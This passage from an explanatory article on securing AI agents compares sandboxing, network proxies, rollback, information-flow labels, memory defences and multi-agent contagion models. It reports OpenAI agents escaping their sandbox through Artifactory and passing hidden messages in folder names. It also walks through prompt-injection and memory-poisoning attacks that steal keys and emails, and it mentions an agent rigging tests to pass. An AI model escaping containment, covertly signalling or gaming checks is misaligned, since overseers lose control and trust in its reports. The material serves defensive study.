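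Geiger ran the attack commands directly instead of waiting for the model to obey the planted text. That is a reasonable way to test limits that should hold whatever the model decides, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would get that far. Red Hat also sells the microVM product, and each attack fell in a gap that one of the two products leaves, so the tidy result is not very surprising. More importantly, the proxy allowed only one destination, the server running the model. A working coding agent also needs to download packages, and Geiger didn't test whether data could leave through a permitted destination. Still, Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so even this small comparison is useful.

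### One package installation, layer by layer

Suppose the coder in the software team installs a library for reading dates. The package contains an attacker's script, which runs during installation, searches for keys and tries to send them out. The coder has acted reasonably, and nobody has planted text in its context.

The installation runs in a microVM that holds a copy of the project and little else. The script can't read personal files, the other agents' notes or browser data because the microVM doesn't contain them. File restrictions inside the microVM can limit access further, for example by letting the installer write only to the package folder. The script can still read the project's source code if the coder needs it in the same sandbox.

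Next, the script tries to contact the attacker's server. A default-deny firewall blocks every connection the operator hasn't allowed, so the operator doesn't need to know the attacker's address in advance. The firewall allows connections only to a proxy outside the microVM, where the script can't change the rules.

The proxy compares each request with an allowlist of approved destinations. Most allowlists name domains, which is fairly coarse. *Sandlock*'s design can also check a web request's method and path, so an operator could let the coder download from the package site but not upload to it. Data can still leave through tools and sites the coder is allowed to use, so operators need controls on information as well as destinations.

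An allowlist also can't detect harmful content from an approved site. The package with the malicious script came from an approved site. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it.

The script now looks for the repository key, which the coder needs to submit its change. If the key is in an environment variable, as the API keys were in Geiger's test, the script can read it. A credential broker avoids this by holding the key outside the sandbox. The coder sends its request without a key, and the broker checks the request and adds the key on the way out. Firecracker suits this arrangement because, as *Tracekit Box* explains, the host controls exactly which channels a microVM gets.

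A broker prevents a key from being stolen, but not necessarily from being misused. The script could send the broker a request to submit malicious code to the repository, and the request would carry a valid key. The broker therefore needs rules about what each key may do. Permissions can also be temporary. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that gives an agent permissions for one subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends.

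### Undoing the installation

The installation has still changed the microVM's files, and the script may have left a program running. The operator can throw the sandbox away or, if they took a snapshot (a saved copy of the sandbox's state) beforehand, roll back to it.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents a system that does this automatically. It runs commands on a safe list immediately and blocks those on a destructive list. For any other command, such as one that installs a package, it saves a copy of the files, runs the command and restores the copy if the command reports an error. Yan reported that the system blocked all high-risk commands and rolled back all failures.

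The first figure comes from 20 attempts to run commands that were already on the forbidden list. It shows that the program follows its list, but not that the list is good enough. Rashidi cites a much harder test, in which a system called ShellSieve looked for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. It found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

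The second figure does not reflect a more basic problem, which is that the system rolls back only when a command reports an error. The malicious date library would install successfully while its script searched for keys, so the system would keep the result and delete the saved copy. Yan also reported a slowdown of 14.5%, but one installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, a slowdown of about 39%.

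*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design that runs each command in a container with the network turned off, without waiting for an error. It records what the command does and holds back the output until an approver decides whether the task permits those effects. The record would show the date library's script reading a file and then trying to contact an unknown server. But the installer couldn't download anything either with the network off, so someone would have to put the package in the container beforehand.

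Frequent snapshots used to be slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that try several solutions to a coding task and go back when one fails. E2B, a sandbox built on Firecracker, took about 1,072 milliseconds to save its state and 425 to restore it. The average step changed only about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files, so the DeltaBox system saves only the changes. Each save takes about 11 milliseconds of work, done while the agent waits for the model, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of total time in the older systems and 1 to 2% in DeltaBox.

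DeltaBox restores files and running programs together. If it restored only the files, a program could keep using information about files that no longer exist.

Dong and colleagues tested speed and correctness, but not attacks. Part of the speed comes from restoring programs inside a running microVM rather than restoring the whole machine. If the malicious script had taken over the microVM's kernel, the takeover would probably survive such a rollback. Discarding the whole microVM after a suspected attack would be safer, though slower.

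Restoring a snapshot cannot bring back data that has already left or unsend an email, as Yan acknowledged. Some actions can be partly undone by a second action, such as shutting down a rented server that the agent should not have started. A leaked key can only be revoked, in the hope that nobody has used it yet. Rollback therefore depends on the network controls having worked.

### Controlling a browser agent

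Package requests are fairly easy to check because they have a simple form. The researcher agent in the software team has a browser, and if it also had access to someone's logged-in accounts, an allowlist of domains wouldn't offer much protection, because the same website lets a user both read and delete messages.

Rules about clicks don't work well either, because the same spot on the screen may do different things on different pages. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's servers. An action that changes something on the site usually has to be sent as one of these requests, whatever the agent clicks.

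The website's developers publish a list that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order", along with policies that allow or restrict these actions. A model selects the policies each task needs. It sees only the user's request and the available policies, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The user then confirms the selection. The policies can also count requests, which can stop an agent allowed to spend up to $50 on an order from placing two orders of $49.

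For their main security test, Meng and colleagues used two tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent had to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the selected policies let it read and write issues. They assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks such as stealing access tokens and deleting projects, all of which ceLLMate blocked. In a separate test, ceLLMate made a series of GitLab pages take 7.25 to 15% longer to load, depending on how many actions were on the list.

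Every one of these attacks needed an action that the policies forbade, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies, but not that the policies are sufficient. A hijacked agent could still post confidential text in a comment, because commenting was part of its task. ceLLMate also doesn't inspect WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates, and it adds no protection where a website's list of actions is incomplete.

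### OpenAI's redesign

The new research environment that OpenAI described in its August report combines several of these layers. High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of machines restrict its network access. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised agent or service from changing its own network limits.

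OpenAI is giving shared services as much attention as the sandboxes, isolating, restricting or replacing any that agents can still reach. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, even indirectly through another service, although some can use stored copies of web pages.

The design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through unknown flaws. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, because an ordinary configuration change can make a secure system vulnerable. Much of this was still in progress in August, and the company reported no results from attacks on the finished design.

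The incident provides some evidence that separate layers help. On 9 July, two agents independently got through the first layer by gaining full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but the second layer, OpenAI's network controls, blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting Artifactory, which both layers allowed it to use.

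### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much damage such a service can do. Suppose the sandbox fails to contain an agent in 1% of runs, and a separate network layer also fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of runs, or one in 10,000.

Now add a shared package service that agents can reach through both layers, and suppose it gives them a way out in 0.5% of runs. An agent escapes if both layers fail or if the service does:

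1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0051

The risk is now about 0.51% per run. Nearly all of it comes from the service, so adding more layers that the service also bypasses would barely reduce it.

| Design | Chance of escape per run |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared service | 0.01% |
| Two layers and the shared service | 0.51% |
| Three layers and the shared service | 0.50% |
| Two layers and a service that fails half as often | 0.26% |

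Layers can also depend on each other even when no service bypasses them. If both rely on the same kernel, an attacker who gets through one may find it easier to get through the other. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails once the first has. If the second layer fails in half of the runs where the first has failed, the joint risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is 50 times the risk if the layers were independent. OpenShell's proxy has this weakness when it shares a kernel with the agent, and putting the proxy on a different machine would remove that particular dependency.

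Small differences in the escape rate per run become large differences in overall risk when a company runs many agents. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 9.5% if the rate is 0.01% per run, but 99.4% if it is 0.51%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests in July.

Real agents pose a greater risk than the calculation suggests, because their attempts are not independent. A software flaw is present in every run, rather than appearing at random in one out of a hundred, so once one agent finds it and tells the others, they can all use it. The agents used Artifactory both to escape and to exchange messages, so the same service raised the chance of a first escape and made later ones easier.

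Removing a shared service usually means giving something up. For each run, an operator could copy a fixed set of packages into the sandbox before the agent starts, so that the agent never contacts a live service. The coder could then install only the packages somebody had expected it to need.

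## The case for controlling what information reaches and leaves an agent

An agent in a perfect virtual machine can still leak a secret through the email tool its operator gave it. The email travels by an approved route and looks like any other email, so neither the virtual machine nor the firewall stops it. Some designers therefore try to control the data rather than the machine that handles it.

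### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts an instruction in the content, the model follows it because it can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source, and the agent sends the data out. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison's example was a GitHub connector that could read issues filed by the public, read private code, and expose that code in pull requests (proposed code changes).

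This kind of theft requires an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text that can carry an attacker's instructions, and has an outbound channel. Removing any one of the three stops it. Willison listed leaks of this kind in more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, and noted that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outbound route. Finding every such route is hard, because stolen data can leave in a request to load an image or in a link that the user clicks.

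The choice of which capability to remove matters more when the risk is an agent taking shortcuts. An agent that reads only trusted text might still paste a key into an outside debugging service to save time, and only removing the key or the outbound channel would prevent this. None of the three removals does much to prevent other kinds of damage. For example, an agent with no outbound channel can still obey a planted instruction to delete files.

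The condition also applies to a team as a whole. In the software team, both the researcher and the coder can send requests outside, but the researcher has no private data and the coder has no browser. Neither starts with all three capabilities, but the coder gains the third when it reads the researcher's notes.

The company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, by hiding an instruction in tiny type on a web page that offered an integration guide. As Willison (2025) recounted in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the text led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a second agent with a browser.

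Vendors also sell filters that try to recognise malicious instructions. Willison distrusted claims that such products catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

### Labels and checks

Information-flow control tracks where a text came from and who may read it, which is simpler than judging whether the text looks malicious. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes how to do this for agents. Its harness attaches a label to every message, tool result and stored value. The label marks the data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it.

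When an agent mixes data, the harness combines the labels. The mixture is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every part. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context. This is cautious, since the model may have ignored most of what it read, but there is no precise way to track which parts of the context influenced the output. One untrusted email therefore causes everything the model writes afterwards to be labeled untrusted.

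Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues gave two basic rules:

- **Integrity:** a consequential action, such as making a payment, may go ahead only if the request for it, including its details, is trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a message may go out only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule can't stop a planted instruction from influencing the agent, but it limits what the instruction can achieve. It also prevents leaks when there is no attacker. If the coder had read only trusted text and tried to paste the repository key into an outside debugging service, the integrity rule would allow the call, but the confidentiality rule would block it because the service isn't a permitted reader of the key.

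An ordinary program in the harness applies both rules, so it could serve as the kind of reference monitor that Anderson described.

### One poisoned page in the software team

Suppose the coordinator asks the team to fix an error in the company's product, and the researcher finds a web page about the error. The page contains a planted instruction to get help by posting the full configuration file on the library's public issue page. The issue page is on the site that hosts the company's own code, so the coder's network rules allow connections to it. The configuration file contains a database password.

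Without labels, the advice reaches the coder through the researcher's notes, and the coder posts the file, even though every agent stays in its sandbox and connects only to approved sites.

With labels, the harness updates the status of each agent's context as the work proceeds.

| Event | Is the agent's context trusted? | Who may read what it writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator passes on the request | Yes | Anyone |
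| Researcher opens the page and writes a note | No | Anyone |
| Coder opens the configuration file | Yes | Staff |
| Coder reads the researcher's note | No | Staff |

The note keeps its untrusted label in the shared memory, and the coder's context takes on that label when the coder reads the note. When the coder tries to post the file, both rules block the call, one because the context is untrusted and the other because the public isn't on the list of readers.

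But the integrity rule also stops the coder from submitting its finished fix, because changing the company's code is a consequential action too. The harness has prevented most of the work along with the theft, an outcome that much of the research on information-flow control for agents tries to avoid.

### Planning before reading

One defence is to have the agent choose its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this design, called plan-then-execute. A planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and a separate executor carries them out. At each step, the executor should have only the tool it needs. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the result, the executor has a calculator but no email tool while it does the sum.

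A planted instruction can't add a step to a finished plan, but it can affect the data passed between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues gave the example of a plan to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can get malicious text into that email without changing the plan.

A fixed plan may also become useless if the researcher discovers that the error comes from a different library. The planner can write a new one, but if it reads the researcher's findings first, the attacker has another chance to influence it.

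A more flexible approach is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planner chooses the actions without seeing untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues) as implementations of this pattern. Both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, so the planner can take actions that the data would otherwise have blocked.

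In FIDES, the harness puts an untrusted tool result into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To forward three emails to a colleague, the planner can fetch the emails and pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading them. If the next step depends on what the emails contain, the planner queries the quarantined model. The harness can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

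The format limits how much influence an attacker can have. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, while a free sentence can carry a new instruction. A policy might therefore let the planner act on a single untrusted bit. The coder in the software team could ask whether the researcher's note reports a change to a particular function, receive "yes", and submit its fix without the advice to post the configuration file ever entering its context.

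### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with instructions planted in the data. In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, but 21 did when the researchers turned the checks off.

AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This makes the zero a little less impressive than it looks, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The operator would have to mark far more fields as untrusted or accept some risk.

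The researchers also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut task completion from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the lost 42 percentage points. On the travel tasks, FIDES lowered completion further. Many of these tasks used tools that the policies permitted even in an untrusted context, so hiding text in variables gained nothing, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks in FIDES.

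Better models won't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. If a user wants an agent to obey a document from an outsider, somebody has to decide that the document is trustworthy, since that can't be determined from the labels.

### Separating apps and tasks

Other designs limit the information each part of a system can access, instead of labelling everything. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to assistants that run apps from different developers. In an ordinary assistant, all the apps share one context, so one app's description can change how the model uses another. IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, selects the apps needed, and passes each one only the data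 for its part of the job.

Apps can cooperate only through the hub, in message formats declared beforehand. Ordinary code handles the exchange, and the user must approve it unless they have already given lasting permission. In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app told the model to add $10 to a rival's fares. The attack worked when the apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT. In another test, which had no attacker, a travel app asked vaguely for personal information. The ordinary assistant sent it the user's history of heart surgery, which the user had given to a medical app. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first.

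Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and the hub added a warning to each one. A user who heeded every warning would have stopped all of these attacks, while one who approved every request could have let through about 120. The test didn't include real users, who would fall somewhere between the two.

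With this separation, IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as well as the ordinary assistant did, and it took less than 30% longer for 75.73% of the queries. It isn't designed to protect an app from malicious content in the app's own data, so an email app that reads a poisoned message can still misuse whatever it has access to.

In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) proposed AgentSandbox, which is different from the Agent Sandbox project for server clusters. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it starts a short-lived agent to deal with them, which disappears when the task ends. A data minimiser selects the personal details the short-lived agent needs, a firewall checks its messages to and from the outside, and another filter checks its results before the persistent agent receives them.

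Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris and a hacked hotel service asks for the user's social security number. The short-lived agent can't reveal the number because the data minimiser never supplied it. This removes access to private data, one of the three dangerous capabilities, but leaves the other two, so it suits tasks that require communicating with untrusted parties.

In a preliminary test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 4.34% of the time on average, compared with about 44% without the defence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 82.00% of its tasks with the defence and 83.81% without it. This loss is much smaller than the one with FIDES, but Zhang and colleagues used a different attack, and their system offers a weaker kind of protection. Its data minimiser follows policies that the system refines by trial and error to balance privacy against task success. It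 may therefore make mistakes on unfamiliar requests, whereas a FIDES policy always gives the same result for the same labels.

### False memories that outlast the session

Ending a session clears the agent's context but not its long-term memory, so a single poisoned email can cause harm weeks later in a conversation unrelated to email. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such attacks work.

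In one attack on a simulated email assistant, the attacker sends a single email with a hidden instruction to forward any message in which the user discusses a topic such as tax. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, it saves the instruction to memory. Nothing happens until the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income. The assistant then retrieves the instruction and emails the user's message to the attacker.

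Memory can make a planted instruction more persuasive. Many defences warn the model to be careful with tool results, but the harness puts retrieved memories into the system prompt, which models learn to trust most. An instruction that arrived in a suspicious email can then appear as if the operator had written it.

The researchers used an automated search to write the emails. A model proposed eight variants at a time, the program tried each on the assistant, and the search continued from the best ones for up to 40 rounds. They then tested the winning emails on new conversations, using four kinds of memory:

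| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts the agent writes with a tool | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0, where a second model extracts facts | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversation kept in the context | 100% | 60% |

These are the success rates with 100 harmless sessions between the poisoned email and the sensitive question. Success didn't decline steadily with more sessions, so waiting doesn't make a false memory safe. The exact figures are noisy. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions for two of the memory types, the results varied a lot.

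The searchable memory retrieved only the eight pieces most relevant to the user's message. This suits an attacker who has planted an instruction about tax, because the instruction stays out of most conversations and is retrieved when the user mentions tax, which is when there is something to steal. Limiting an agent to relevant memories therefore offers little protection unless the system also checks where the memories came from.

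### Defences for memory

Das and colleagues tried four defences. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable memory. Usefulness is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only what the user writes | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing from a session that reads email | 5% | 71% |
| Cut stored items to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
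| Label memories and block sending from untrusted sessions | 0% | 71% |

The averages hide some complete failures. An assistant that stores only the user's words mostly forgets its own suggestions, so it can't continue a plan it proposed last week. The labelling policy prevents the assistant from reading an email and then replying to it. This may not matter for an assistant that only answers questions, but it would stop one that mainly handles email from doing its job.

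The labelling policy is the only one of the four with a proof. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in one session to cause a theft in another. The agent read email in the first session, so the harness marked that session untrusted, and the memory the agent wrote there carries the same label. The instruction can take effect in the second session only if the agent retrieves that memory, and retrieving it makes the second session untrusted too. The harness blocks all sending from untrusted sessions, so the theft can't happen.

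The proof assumes that the label follows the content. If the agent rewrites the instruction as a trusted memory, the proof fails. An attacker could also exploit the policy to cause a nuisance by planting a memory that matches many ordinary questions. This would make many sessions untrusted and leave the assistant unable to send email in them.

Labeling each memory entry with its exact source would help operators repair an agent's memory. Suppose an operator discovers in session 110 that session 10 stored a false entry. Rolling the whole memory back to session 9 would remove it, along with everything useful from the next hundred sessions. With the labels, the operator could delete only the false entry and whatever the agent derived from it. This is harder in a system like Mem0, which merges new facts with old ones, because a single entry may have several sources.

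In the software team, nearly all of the researcher's notes come from the web. A rule against storing untrusted text would keep the researcher from doing its job, so labelled notes and a quarantined reader are probably more practical.

### Who writes the rules

All of this requires somebody to label the data and write the policies. Parts of a single email can need different labels, because a mail server can often verify the sender's address but the sender can write anything in the body. Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers around the tools to attach such labels, and they needed only three general policies for all four groups of tasks in AgentDojo, which suggests the policies may be manageable. The labels are more work because every new tool brings new kinds of data.

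Pirch and colleagues reported that marketplaces offered over a million skills for assistants like OpenClaw by May 2026, and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had documented hundreds of malicious ones. Willison advised people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three dangerous capabilities at once, since no vendor can check every combination for them.

The alternative is to have the user or a model make decisions as they arise. IsolateGPT asks the user, who may get tired of answering. AgentSandbox adjusts its own policies, which saves work but makes protection depend on a model again. Operators also need to know what their agents mostly do to choose a sensible defence, but Das and colleagues found no public data on how people divide their use of email assistants among tasks.

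### Leaks and lies that break no rule

An agent can reveal a secret without putting it in a message. Suppose the coder downloads one package if a customer's name is on a confidential list and another package if it isn't. Neither request contains the name or the list, but anyone who sees which package the coder chose learns one bit. Costa and colleagues acknowledged that their system doesn't prevent such leaks. Preventing them would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after an agent has read anything confidential, which they considered too restrictive. Their model also doesn't cover signals in the timing of actions.

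The harness can also label only the routes it knows about. OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other in folder names on a package service. A harness that treated every response from that service as trusted software would have labeled those messages trusted.

False content is a more ordinary problem. Costa and colleagues gave the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The planner then sends the empty summary to the right person with the right tool, and the user never learns what the emails contained. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them, some because the attack had only altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is reasonable for a test of information flow, but the altered text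 could still mislead a user who relied on it.

In the software team, the poisoned page could falsely claim that a new version of the library checks all its input for malicious code. The coder asks the quarantined model whether the library now does this, receives "yes", and removes the company's own check. The policy allows this because the coder has sent nothing to an outsider and may receive a single untrusted bit. A stricter policy could block even that bit, but then the team could never act on anything the researcher found. A label records where a statement came from, which is often a poor guide to whether it is true. For example, OpenAI's agents got their mistaken belief about the scorer from a genuine paper about the test they were taking.

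## The case for securing the network of agents as a whole

In the software team, the coder usually acts on what the researcher reports, because rechecking every report would duplicate the researcher's work. The team needs this trust to be useful, but it also lets a fault in one agent spread to another. Some researchers therefore want to secure the links between agents as well as the agents and the data they handle.

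### Safe agents in an unsafe system

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls the security of multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. For example, a coding agent that never obeys instructions from a web page may still obey one planted in a research agent's notes.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, makes a similar point about networks in general. In an electricity grid, for example, the lines most likely to bring down the whole network aren't necessarily the largest or most heavily loaded. Hammond and colleagues expect networks that include AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than today's, and larger because software is easy to copy. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) adds that in teams built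 to cooperate, collaboration can amplify errors and spread false information.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined two models to write vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards disabled was willing but less capable. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, and together they succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment shows that two models can together do what each can rarely do alone. It doesn't show that ordinary agents become harmful when they interact, because a person divided the work and one model's safeguards had been disabled. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they are mostly anticipating threats that have not yet been widely observed.

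How safe an agent is depends partly on who can send it messages. It has to act on some messages from other agents to be useful, and nobody can test it on every message they might send. A sceptic could reply, with some truth, that an agent which obeys a bad message was never safe and that its testers had only tried it under easy conditions, but harder tests would still leave some messages untried.

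### Five routes of contamination

Contamination spreads most directly through messages. The researcher sends the coordinator a claim, and the coordinator acts on it or forwards it. According to Jing and colleagues, failure begins when a system treats such messages as trusted reasoning by default. An attacker can also plant an instruction that includes a request to pass it on, so that agents spread it through their normal work.

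Summaries passed upward can hide where a claim came from. The researcher's note might attribute a claim to an anonymous forum post, while the coordinator's summary states it as fact. Summaries can also lose details. In a small test by Hammond and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96% of factual questions from the originals, but under 60% after the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and some of the rewrites were meant to be humorous, so a current agent writing a careful summary would probably lose less.

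An agent without access to confidential data may also be able to work it out from a summary written by an agent that has access.

Shared memory carries a note to agents that have never had contact with the agent that wrote it, including agents that start after the writer has stopped. A false memory can therefore mislead a whole team of agents instead of just one. Jing and colleagues warn that this damage is much harder to undo than damage to a single agent. By the time an operator finds the bad note, other agents may have acted on it and written notes of their own.

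A shared tool can spread contamination between agents even if they exchange no text. If the coder alters the test machine so that every test passes, the reviewer gets false results.

When agents share credentials, an attacker who compromises one can act as the others. If the coder and the reviewer log in with the same key, an attacker who takes over the coder can also approve its changes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments reuse accounts created for people or for other services. It is then often impossible to tell from the records which agent did what, which makes it hard to know which one to stop.

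### Agents that are broken into and agents that are persuaded

Suppose an attacker controls the coder and wants the reviewer to approve a harmful change. The attacker could use a flaw in the test machine to take over the reviewer's sandbox. Or the coder could send the reviewer a message claiming that the coordinator has already cleared the change as an emergency. If the reviewer accepts the claim, it approves the change with its own valid permission. Its sandbox is intact, its key is still secret, and the log shows an ordinary approval.

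Operators can deal with a break-in by fixing the flaw, rebuilding the sandbox and revoking the keys. None of this helps when a message has persuaded an agent, because the agent would do the same thing if it read the message again.

Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were closer to the persuaded kind, although the posts that drew them in were mostly sincere.

### A model with two layers

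Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put both kinds of spread into one formula. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, and their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. The formula is:

β_eff = *cq* + *c′p*

- *c* is the average number of technical links per agent, such as shared tools and shared credentials.
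- *q* is the chance that a compromise crosses any one technical link.
- *c′* is the average number of other agents whose context an agent can put text into.
- *p* is the chance that an agent takes the harmful action when a compromised agent asks it to.
- β_eff is the effective branching ratio, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises directly.

If β_eff is below 1, each round of compromise is smaller on average than the last, so the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it starts to run out of new agents to compromise.

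The model assumes a large random graph, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to have a link. If a large outbreak happens, it reaches a share *S* of all agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−β_eff *S*)

This equation follows from the fact that an agent escapes only if none of its links passes the compromise to it. When a share *S* of the agents is compromised, an agent has on average β_eff × *S* links that would pass it on, and the chance that it has none is e^(−β_eff *S*). The share that doesn't escape, 1 − e^(−β_eff *S*), is *S* itself. In this model, *S* is also the chance that compromising one randomly chosen agent leads to a large outbreak.

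Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has *c* = 3, *q* = 0.1, *c′* = 8 and *p* = 0.15. The technical layer contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the persuasion layer 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, so β_eff is 1.5 and *S* is about 0.58. One compromised agent therefore has about a 58% chance of starting a large outbreak, which would reach about 58% of the fleet. An inspector who checked only the technical layer would find a branching ratio of 0.3 and call the fleet safe.

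If each agent writes to three others instead of eight, β_eff falls to 0.3 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.75. The first agent compromises 0.75 others on average, those compromise 0.75² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first.

| Change to the fleet | *cq* | *c′p* | β_eff | Result of one compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 58% chance of a large outbreak |
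| Remove every technical link | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 31% chance of a large outbreak |
| Halve *p* to 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| Cut *c′* to 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 4 agents on average |
| Halve *p* and cut *c′* to 3 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.525 | About 2 agents on average |

Adding the two layers is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the compromise in both ways. If it could only persuade others, the threshold would depend on whichever of *cq* and *c′p* is larger. The fleet in this example would still be at risk of a large outbreak, because *c′p* alone is 1.2. But Nagaraj and Lee's example, with *cq* = 0.8 and *c′p* = 0.4, is above the threshold only if the layers add. They think the layers usually add when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action often involves writing something that other agents will read.

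A bigger problem is that nobody knows the real values. Nagaraj and Lee chose theirs for illustration, and they point out that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. To support the idea that *p* is not negligible, they cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which agents made trading decisions. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of the decisions were outright errors, even though the prompt restated the probabilities in full. So presentation can mislead a model, but the experiment is weak evidence about *p* because no other agent was trying to persuade these ones. For now, the formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting outbreaks.

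### Hubs, coordinators and shared stores

The average number of links per agent can hide most of the risk. Suppose a team has a coordinator that can message all 19 workers, and each worker can message only the coordinator, for an average of 1.9 outgoing links per agent. Suppose also, leaving aside the technical layer, that a compromised agent has a 15% chance of persuading each agent it can message.

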